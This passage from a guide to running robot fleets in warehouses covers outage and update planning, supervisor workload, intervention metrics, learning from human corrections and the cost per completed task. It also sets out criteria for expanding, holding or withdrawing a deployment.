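With local operation, robots can keep working when the site loses its internet connection. A server in the building can assign tasks and direct traffic, using a recent copy of the stock records and orders. The site needs the server, a spare and someone to maintain them, and it has to reconcile two sets of records once the connection returns. Rodríguez García and colleagues found that some companies already run their automation locally, but see less of what is happening across their sites.

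Drug companies in the same study go further. They have two connections to the power grid, batteries, diesel generators and two telecom providers, and they keep copies of their warehouse systems in three places. That would be excessive for most shops, but a smaller site could start with batteries for its server and wireless equipment. Carrier robots have their own batteries, so without this backup they may stop in a power cut only because they no longer receive instructions.

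At least one copy of the data and software should be kept where an intruder on the network can't reach it. Older copies should be kept too, because a recent one may contain whatever an intruder left behind. The intruder at Askul had access for four months before doing any visible damage.

Updates should go to a few robots first. If the warehouse updates three robots and the new software triples how often they need help, the whole fleet sends about 22 requests an hour, which one supervisor can still handle. Over an eight-hour shift, those three robots would send about 43 requests instead of the usual 14, so the fault would be obvious. A one-hour trial would be much less reliable because it would compare about five requests with the usual two.

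The site also needs a rollback, a tested way to restore the previous version. Staging delays improvements for the other 27 robots, including repairs to security flaws. For an urgent security repair, the site might shorten the trial to an hour with someone watching closely. Customers of cloud software may have no control over the update schedule, so they should settle it in the contract.

### Reducing the load on supervisors

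The fleet software can limit requests during a surge by allowing each robot only one open request, withdrawing requests that no longer matter, and grouping those with the same cause so that one answer from a supervisor covers them all. These features take some programming. For the new wrapper, the supervisor might send every parcel that has it to a packing bench, which leaves extra work for the packers.

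A mistake in a group answer also affects every robot that receives it. The remote agent who misjudged the school bus in Austin misdirected one car, but the same answer sent to a fleet could misdirect hundreds. A second person should approve any group answer that lets robots proceed where they would otherwise wait, and the answer should expire after about an hour. The limit must never block a warning about danger to people.

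The second supervisor, who is worth ten robots in a surge, can do another job the rest of the time. For example, a packer trained as a supervisor can step in within minutes. The site has to pay for training and regular practice, and it loses the packing that person would otherwise have done. Remote staff shared with other sites are a less dependable reserve, because a faulty update or cloud outage may hit all the sites at once.

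### Suspending service before the aisles fill up

Taking robots out of service early reduces output by less than the number of parked robots suggests. In the surge with one supervisor, about 17 robots run and 13 stand wherever they got stuck. If the supervisor instead sends 13 robots to parking places and keeps 17 in service, on average about 14 would be running and three stopped, and each stop would last seven minutes instead of 27. The warehouse would lose the output of fewer than three robots and have ten fewer blocking its aisles. It may lose no output at all if blocked aisles stop other carriers.

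Deciding to park part of the fleet is hard under pressure, because parking robots always loses work and the problem may clear up without it. During a power outage, Waymo waited partly because it expected the power to come back sooner. The site should set a rule in advance, for example that the supervisor parks half the fleet when six robots have been waiting more than ten minutes. The supervisor on duty should be able to do this without a manager's approval.

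Robots also need somewhere to go when they fail. On 31 March 2026, more than 100 driverless taxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped at once in Wuhan. They didn't pull over, and some stood in the middle lanes of ring roads (The Next Web, 2026). Passengers were stuck for up to two hours, and a few weeks later China suspended new permits for autonomous driving nationwide (Gioino, 2026). Police blamed a "system failure" and were still investigating the cause on 1 April (Reuters, 2026).

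An indoor carrier may have to find a parking place without help from the system that failed, so it should keep a map of waiting places on board. Under VDA 5050, a carrier that loses contact with the controller stops at the end of the last section of route the controller released. Each section should therefore end where a carrier can stand without blocking anything. The main drawback is the floor space this takes. Thirty carriers that need two square metres each would take up 60 square metres, though some can wait at charging points.

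### Working by hand, and practising it

In November 2024, an attack on the software supplier Blue Yonder left the British supermarket chain Morrisons without the system it used to manage its fresh-food warehouses. Rodríguez García and colleagues report that most of the warehouses went back to working by hand. Working by hand is possible where people can reach the shelves and have some record of what is on them. It may be impossible in dense automated storage, where robots move over a solid block of bins with no aisles for people.

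A buyer should ask how the site would cope with many robots failing at once before choosing a layout. Preparing a site with ordinary aisles is fairly cheap. The site needs trolleys, paper labels, a list of stock locations that someone saves outside the main system every few hours, and enough people who remember how to use them. Staff won't match the robots' output, so the site has to decide in advance which orders come first. A hospital, for example, would put blood samples and urgent medicines before linen.

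Staff will probably find the gaps in these plans only by trying them. Twice a year, the site could disconnect the network for half an hour in a quiet period, after warning everyone that it is a drill. The imagined warehouse would lose 15 robot-hours in each drill, about 6% of one shift's capacity. An observer should time how long it takes for someone to notice, for the robots to reach their waiting places and for staff to send out the first order by hand. Staff should also phone the supplier's emergency number to check how long it takes to get an answer. San Francisco's dispatchers learned how long the wait could be only when they needed one.

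The drill should include the restart. After a long power cut, most carriers will need to charge at the same time, and if all 30 set off together they may jam the first junction, much as Coco's robots blocked the pavement. The supervisor can release five at a time and wait until each group is working normally before sending the next. After a cyberattack, the robots should stay switched off until security staff have confirmed that the fleet software and its commands are genuine.

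## Deciding whether to expand, hold or withdraw

After a few months, a site has records of every robot stop and the cost of every hour, which managers can use to decide whether to expand, hold or withdraw. Adding robots multiplies whatever help the current ones still need, so managers should first check whether that need is shrinking, and then whether the robots do the work for less than it cost by hand.

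### Are the robots needing less help?

The most useful trend to track is the minutes people spend on interventions per 100 completed tasks, with interventions defined as they were in the acceptance test. The number of interventions can fall while the total time spent on them rises, if ten-minute visits replace ten-second clicks.

A change in the mix of work can distort the trend in how often robots need help. Suppose robots need help with 1% of familiar goods, and new software lowers that to 0.8%. In the same month, the site adds a product range that makes up a fifth of the volume, and robots need help with 5% of it. The overall rate rises to 1.64%, although the robots have improved. Tracking the rate for a fixed set of goods alongside the overall rate avoids this confusion.

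The number of interventions also varies by chance. The imagined warehouse has about 1,440 in ten shifts. If they are independent, a 5% fall over the next ten shifts could easily be due to chance, but a 10% fall probably isn't.

The rate of help requests can also fall without any improvement in the robots. If the supplier lowers the confidence level below which an arm asks for help, requests drop at once and unnoticed mistakes rise. Staff may also stop logging the minor help they give. A falling rate is therefore weak evidence of improvement without the error rate from checked samples of finished work.

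Some recent results from working robots are encouraging. *Nomagic's new AI lab headed by former Google DeepMind researcher claims success* (Kahn, 2026) reports on a Warsaw company whose robot arms pick and pack online orders. Nomagic used a new AI model for the situations where its robots most often got stuck, and says this roughly halved the interventions those situations caused in live operations. The older software still checks the model's work and enforces safety. The founder of the first customer, the Swiss retailer Brack.Alltron, says the robots now run autonomous shifts at night and on Sundays. Kahn doesn't give the earlier intervention rate, so the robots may still need help fairly often.

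Physical Intelligence (2026), which develops AI models for robots, published results from two companies that use its models at customer sites. When it included data from Weave, whose robots fold laundry, in the model's initial training, Weave's interventions per load fell by 50% and repeated missed grasps by 42%. A robot from Ultra, the other company, packed orders for a full shift at "96.4% autonomy". If that means the robot worked autonomously for 96.4% of an eight-hour shift, people were in control for about 17 minutes.

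*ARMADA* (2025) describes a system in which several robots share human help. Its intervention rate fell by 23.3 percentage points over two rounds of retraining, compared with 8.8 points for an earlier method called Sirius. But ARMADA started with a higher rate, so it had more room to improve.

Output totals can't replace such figures. Robotics & Automation News' *Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have autonomously unloaded 50 million boxes* (2026), for example, gives a total of 800,000 boxes a week.

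### Turning the log into fixes

To use the log, someone has to group the interventions by cause, add up the minutes spent on each, and start with the cause that took the most time. The pattern usually suggests what to change.

| What the log shows | What to change | Possible fix |
|---|---|---|
| Carriers stop at the same corner every morning | The site | Move the place where drivers leave pallets |
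| Robots wait for confirmations that never come | The software | Let a scan at any bench close the task |
| Arms misjudge one kind of wrapper | The learned behaviour | Retrain on corrected examples |
| Rare stops with nothing in common | Nothing yet | Keep a person available |

A site should try cheap physical fixes before retraining. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (2026) shows how the two can be combined. At a Siemens factory in Erlangen, Germany, two robot arms had to take a transparent bag of accessories from a pile and tuck it into a box so that the lid would close flat.

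The engineers added fixtures to hold the box and the bin still, and light panels. They rewrote the control software so that the arms moved smoothly. People shake the bag to settle its contents, but the model had no memory and couldn't learn a repeated motion, so the engineers had the arm lift the bag and let gravity settle the contents instead. They also recorded 242 examples of recovering from mistakes such as a failed grasp.

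The team trained the robot in three rounds, from tidy piles to fully scrambled ones, and required at least 70% success before starting the next round. The final success rate still fell short of expectations. In 65% of the failures in the hardest trials, part of the bag's contents stayed on top of the product. The published percentages imply at least 13 failures in one trial that began with 30 bags.

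Cameras with a poor view of the bag caused a large share of the failures. Thousands more demonstrations might have done little about that, but the engineers suggest also using the second arm's camera, which could help quickly.

### How a correction changes the robot's behaviour

When a crew chief clicks on a parcel, the correction is a picture paired with the right answer. When someone takes over by teleoperation, it is a series of camera images paired with the person's movements. Either can become training material:

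1. The robot works, and the system records what it sensed and did.
2. A person answers or takes over, and the system marks that part of the record as human.
3. Staff note whether the task succeeded and remove examples the robot shouldn't copy.
4. Engineers retrain the model on the old and new examples together, which makes it more likely to do what the person did in a similar situation.
5. They test the new version on cases they kept out of training, then install it on a few robots before the rest.

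Because robots in a fleet can share one model, a correction to one of them can improve them all. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, studied who should get the corrections when there are many more robots than people. Their best method gave priority to robots that had stopped, then to those whose software was uncertain, then to those at risk of getting stuck. They judged each method by its return on human effort:

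return = (people ÷ robots) × total reward ÷ (1 + total human time)

In the experiments, the reward was one point per completed task. The 1 in the denominator only prevents division by zero when nobody helps. In simulations with 100 robots and ten supervisors, the best method's return was up to 8.8 times that of the alternatives. The advantage was small in a physical test, where two people helped four robot arms push cubes around.

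The simulated supervisors were computer programs that had perfect knowledge of every robot's situation and switched between robots instantly, so a real team would do worse. The system learned from remote steering, but it added nothing to its training data when a person physically reset a robot. A wrangler's visits may likewise not help the robot learn unless someone records what went wrong.

A robot that only copies people can't become much better than they are. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe a method from Physical Intelligence, called RECAP, that also learns from the robot's own attempts. Someone marks each attempt as a success or a failure. A second model then learns to estimate, from the camera images, how many steps remain until the task is done. This gives a score for each part of an attempt:

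advantage = steps expected before − steps taken − steps expected afterwards

Suppose the model predicts that 40 steps remain. Ten steps later it predicts 20, so the advantage is 40 − 10 − 20 = 10, and the robot did better than expected. If the robot had dropped the box and the estimate had risen to 60, the advantage would be −30. The main model trains on both good and bad actions, each labeled as good enough or not. At work, the software prompts it for actions labeled good enough, so the robot can learn from its failures without repeating them.

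On some of the hardest tasks in the company's own tests, RECAP more than doubled output and roughly halved the failure rate. During the tests, one robot made espresso for 13 hours straight, and others assembled boxes that a factory uses for packaging.

RECAP alternates between collecting data and retraining. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) instead updated the model while the robots worked. The team, mostly from AGIBOT, used 16 two-armed robots on eight tasks, from restocking groceries to making tea. The robots reached an average success rate of 95%, typically after a few hours of practice. At four minutes a task, a robot with that success rate would still fail about once every 80 minutes.

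According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), this kind of trial-and-error learning from deployed robots has recently become practical at scale. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) tests whether fleets of up to 96 robots can improve without new human corrections. If such methods work in ordinary workplaces, robots could improve without supervisors demonstrating every fix.

### Corrections to keep out of training

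People's corrections are often poor training examples for robots. *Q-OIL* (2026) analysed how people intervene when robot arms go wrong and found that their corrections were less than ideal and could diverge from what the robot was learning. It concludes that training methods have to tolerate bad corrections. A site can also reduce the number of bad corrections that reach the training data.

Wrong answers should be left out of the training data, even if they caused no harm. If nobody had corrected the Waymo agent in Austin who answered "No" about the school bus, other cars could have learned to drive past. A novice's takeover of a robot that was about to free itself should also be left out. Some good decisions are unsuitable too. For example, a supervisor might let a carrier use a pedestrian lane during a flood, but it shouldn't do so on an ordinary day. Plus One leaves out burst boxes for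 a similar reason.

The training method affects how strict this selection has to be. A model trained only to imitate will copy mistakes, so the Siemens engineers reviewed every demonstration by hand and removed the faulty ones, fewer than 5%. A method like RECAP can use a failed attempt if it is labelled correctly. However, somebody still has to mark an attempt as a failure if it finished the task quickly but broke a rule, because the method can't detect the violation itself.

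Staged failures make weaker training data than real ones. The Siemens team steered the robot into failure before recording a recovery, and they acknowledge that these positions may differ from the ones the robot gets into by itself. They recommend letting the robot run until it fails and then taking over. A site should also keep a random share of its corrected cases, perhaps a fifth, out of training and use them to test each new version, because a model tested only on problems it has trained on can look better than it is.

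### Why progress stalls or reverses

The first fixes remove the common problems, and the problems that remain are rarer and harder to learn from. A fault that affects one attempt in 100,000 would occur about once every seven shifts in the imagined warehouse, so collecting 50 examples would take almost 350 shifts. A supplier that pooled records from 100 similar sites would collect that many in little more than a day.

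This gives large fleets an advantage, provided customers agree to share their data and the supplier keeps it. Wulfmeier complains in *A Humble Pivot for Physical Artificial Intelligence* that most data from working robots goes to waste. He is chief scientist at Nomagic, which trains its models on such data, so he has an interest in saying this. But a buyer can easily check whether the supplier stores corrections and how often it retrains.

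A robot that has learned to work alone can need help again when the goods change. Nieves of Plus One told Robotics 24/7 that software trained on every product in a warehouse would run alone "for about two days" before a new package or promotional wrapper confused it. He has an interest in saying so, because his company sells human help, and newer models may cope better with a change of wrapper. But he is right that the goods keep changing.

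New sites are a harder test. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports that Figure's humanoids completed 56% of trials of jobs such as folding towels and making beds in 30 homes that were new to them. Without the company's data on human behaviour, they completed 9%. This is rapid progress, and homes vary more than warehouses, but the result also suggests that a robot's record in one building is only a rough guide to its first month in another.

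Software changes carry a similar risk, because retraining a robot for one task can make it worse at another. Retraining by Suay and colleagues barely changed accuracy on the old images, but each update still needs its own test on old cases.

### What a completed task costs

Falling interventions don't guarantee that the robots save money. The basic calculation is:

cost per task = (robots + remote labour + on-site labour, per hour) ÷ tasks completed per hour

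The following prices are illustrative. Each of the imagined warehouse's 30 robots costs $12 an hour, a remote supervisor costs $30 an hour, and a technician who works as the wrangler costs $45 an hour. The supervisor spends two minutes on each intervention, and one intervention in ten then needs ten minutes of the technician's time on site. Every attempt ends in a completed task, with help if necessary.

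| Per hour | 99% of attempts need no help | 95% need no help |
|---|---|---|
| Robots | $360 | $360 |
| Remote supervisors | $30 (one) | $120 (four) |
| Technician's working time | $13 | $58 |
| Total | $403 | $538 |
| Tasks completed | 1,710 | 1,540 |
| Cost per task | about 24 cents | about 35 cents |

The task totals account for time robots spend waiting for a supervisor and getting help, but not time spent waiting for the technician. In the second case, three supervisors would cost slightly less per task, at 34 cents, but each would be busy 82% of the time, well above the 70% at which people's performance starts to suffer.

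Human help costs about 2.5 cents a task when the robots complete 99% of tasks without it, and 11.5 cents when they complete 95%. The site completes 33 tasks for every minute of help at 99%, but fewer than seven at 95%. If a worker costs $30 an hour and completes 100 tasks an hour by hand, each task costs 30 cents. Compared with that, the robots save money at 99%, roughly break even at 97% with three supervisors, and lose money at 95%.

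Further improvement saves less. At 99.9%, the cost falls only to about 22 cents, because the site still pays one supervisor, who now has little to do. Sharing that supervisor among 300 robots would bring the total close to 20 cents, the cost of the robots alone.

The calculation includes the technician's pay only for the minutes spent helping a robot. At 95%, the visits take 77 minutes of technician time per hour, more than one person can provide. If the site has to pay two technicians for the whole hour, the cost rises to 37 cents. At 99%, with one technician paid for the whole hour, it rises to 25 cents.

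Unnoticed mistakes can cost as much as the human help robots need. If one task in 200 goes wrong unnoticed and each mistake costs $5 to put right, that adds 2.5 cents a task, the same as all the human help when robots complete 99% of tasks without it. The total should also include the time that packers and other staff lose to the robots.

Wulfmeier told Kahn that automation often stops making economic sense if a robot needs a person even once an hour. At these prices, whether that is true depends on the kind of help. A six-second click costs five cents, so an arm could need many of them an hour and still be economical. A ten-minute visit costs $7.50, more than half the robot's hourly cost.

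### Prices from a humanoid maker

Actual prices for humanoids have become easier to find because Agility Robotics had to disclose its pricing in a filing before a planned stock market listing. Crowe (2026) writes in *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* that a customer can lease a Digit robot, with software and maintenance, for about $8,500 a month plus a $25,000 deployment fee. The customer can also buy one for about $200,000, plus $20,000 for deployment and $36,000 a year for software and maintenance.

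The hourly cost depends mostly on how many hours a week the robot works. Rojas (2026), in *A warehouse robot's sticker price promises $2 an hour of labor*, spreads the lease and the fee over five years. The robot costs about $17 an hour if it works two ten-hour shifts six days a week, and about $51 if it works 40 hours a week. Agility uses a worker who costs $30.50 an hour for comparison, and at that rate the leased robot becomes cheaper at about 68 hours a week. A purchased Digit on the longer schedule would cost about $13 an hour, close to the figure in the example above.

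The much lower estimate in Rojas' title, from the consultancy Roland Berger, leaves out the purchase or lease. All these comparisons also assume that the robot works as fast as a person. Rojas reports that roughly two humanoids are currently needed to match one worker. In that case, even the $17 robot costs $34 for a worker's output, not counting remote help or a technician.

Agility had sales of $1.8 million in 2025 and an operating loss of $140 million. Its present prices may therefore be a poor guide to what it will have to charge later. A buyer who plans to expand should fix the price of additional robots in the first contract.

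### When every delivery loses money

A robot can succeed most of the time and still lose money. Kim, Seong and colleagues (2025), in *CostNav*, tested this for pavement delivery robots, using a simulated city and prices from public sources such as company filings and injury reports. Their model separates the initial investment from the profit on each delivery:

deliveries needed to break even = initial investment ÷ (revenue per delivery − running cost per delivery)

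If a delivery costs more to run than it earns, there is no break-even point, and every extra delivery adds to the loss. In a simulation of popcorn deliveries, all seven navigation methods lost money over 100 deliveries each. The best, CANVAS, delivered 70% of orders on time and intact but lost $28.40 a run. A manager who compared only losses would have chosen another method, which completed no deliveries on time and lost only $15.75 a run because it hardly moved.

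The largest running cost was injury to pedestrians, at $14.38 a run for CANVAS. That estimate is uncertain because it adapts data from car crashes to a much lighter robot. The model also counts refunds, repairs, electricity and property damage, but not remote supervisors' wages. A site that serves the public needs both this model and the warehouse calculation, because each includes costs that the other leaves out.

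The break-even formula also applies indoors. Suppose the imagined warehouse spent $500,000 on integration and saves six cents on each task. It would need to complete about 8.3 million tasks to recover the money, which would take roughly 4,900 hours at 1,710 tasks an hour. If the robots completed only 95% of tasks unassisted, the warehouse would never recover the money, however many robots it added.

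### Is remote help a trap?

Rudin (2026), in *How to avoid the teleoperation trap in robotics development*, argues that many humanoid companies are building a permanent dependence on human labour. They pay people to operate robots remotely and record demonstrations, hoping that enough data will eventually make the robots independent. But the workplace keeps changing, each variation needs a new demonstration, and demonstrations accumulate only as fast as people can make them. Remote operators also can't feel what the robot touches, so the robots learn from clumsy examples. Rudin writes that if the robots always need this help, those people might as well do the job directly.

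Rudin runs Flexion, which sells the alternative of training robots in simulation. His argument is strongest against robots that need someone to steer them through every unfamiliar situation, and weaker against those that learn from their own successes and failures, as in RECAP, or from a large fleet's ordinary work, as at Nomagic. The halved intervention rates at Nomagic and Weave are also evidence that dependence on human help can fall, though both figures come from companies with something to sell.

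A company can afford permanent help if its robots need little of it. At 99%, the imagined warehouse could pay its 2.5 cents a task for ever and still save money. The danger is expanding before the robots need less help. With 300 robots at 95%, keeping supervisors no more than 70% busy would take about 37 on duty at once, compared with eight or nine at 99%. Rudin asks for data showing that reliance on people decreases over time. A buyer should ask for the same data, and it should include help from the supplier's own staff. Otherwise the buyer may not realise that a low subscription price depends on investors continuing to pay for a large remote team.

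### Expanding on conditions

In November 2026 the logistics contractor GXO and the humanoid maker Apptronik announced a plan to deploy up to 1,000 robots over four years. Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) reports that the plan depends on trials in working warehouses, beginning in 2027. The companies will assess each use, such as picking or moving totes, against agreed targets for productivity, safety and operations. If the trials succeed, the first deployment will start in North America in late 2027.

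The partnership began in June 2024 with what GXO (2024) called an early-stage proof of concept. More than two years later, the companies are still testing which jobs suit the robot. GXO can stop well short of the maximum of 1,000 robots if they perform poorly. Judging each job separately is also sensible, because a humanoid that moves totes well may be bad at packing.

A repeat order is better evidence than a plan, since the customer has seen the robots at work. *Agility's First Humanoid Robot Customer Just Came Back For More* (Koetsier, 2026) reports one such case. But a large company may order more robots to keep learning about them, so another buyer can't assume that the robots already pay for themselves.

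### Criteria for the decision

The thresholds in this table are suggestions, and each site should set its own before the trial ends.

| | Expand | Hold | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human minutes per 100 tasks | On target for three months, including a change of goods or software | Flat, or too early to tell | Still off target after two rounds of agreed fixes |
| Cost per task, with everyone's time | At least 10% below doing it by hand | Higher, but a realistic fall in interventions would be enough | Higher even if the robots never needed help |
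| Safety | No serious hazard left open | A hazard with a known fix, and robots kept away from it meanwhile | A serious hazard that nobody can remove |
| Records | Complete, including the supplier's help | Gaps that the site can fill | The supplier won't share them |

A site should expand only if it meets every condition in the first column, but a single safety or cost failure in the last column is enough reason to withdraw. For example, the robots in the imagined warehouse cost 20 cents a task even if they never need help. If people can do the job for 18 cents, no software improvement will make the robots worth their cost unless they also become faster or cheaper.

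Expansion works best in steps that match the staffing. One supervisor can handle about 35 of these robots, so going from 30 to 40 requires a second. The extra tasks then cost about 25 cents each, slightly more than the average so far, but the second supervisor can handle many more robots. The site should let the rate settle before each further step. Expansion to a new building should start with a small trial there.

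Holding means keeping the current robots, fixing the largest causes of trouble, and setting a date for the next decision. The Siemens packaging robot was a good candidate for holding because its success rate was too low for production, but the engineers knew which cameras and procedures to change. Without a date, a disappointing trial can continue for years because nobody wants to end it.

A site can withdraw robots from only part of the work. Suppose the robots handle 95% of attempts without help, and a tenth of the goods causes 60% of the interventions. If workers handle those goods instead, the robots will handle almost 98% of the remaining attempts without help. The site automates less but may turn a loss into a small profit.

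The cost of a full withdrawal depends on the contract. At Agility's prices, leasing a robot costs less than buying one for about the first three years, assuming the purchased robot has no resale value. After that, buying is cheaper. A site that isn't sure it will keep the robots should lease, provided the contract lets it leave early. The site also needs time to rehire or retrain people for the manual work before the robots go.
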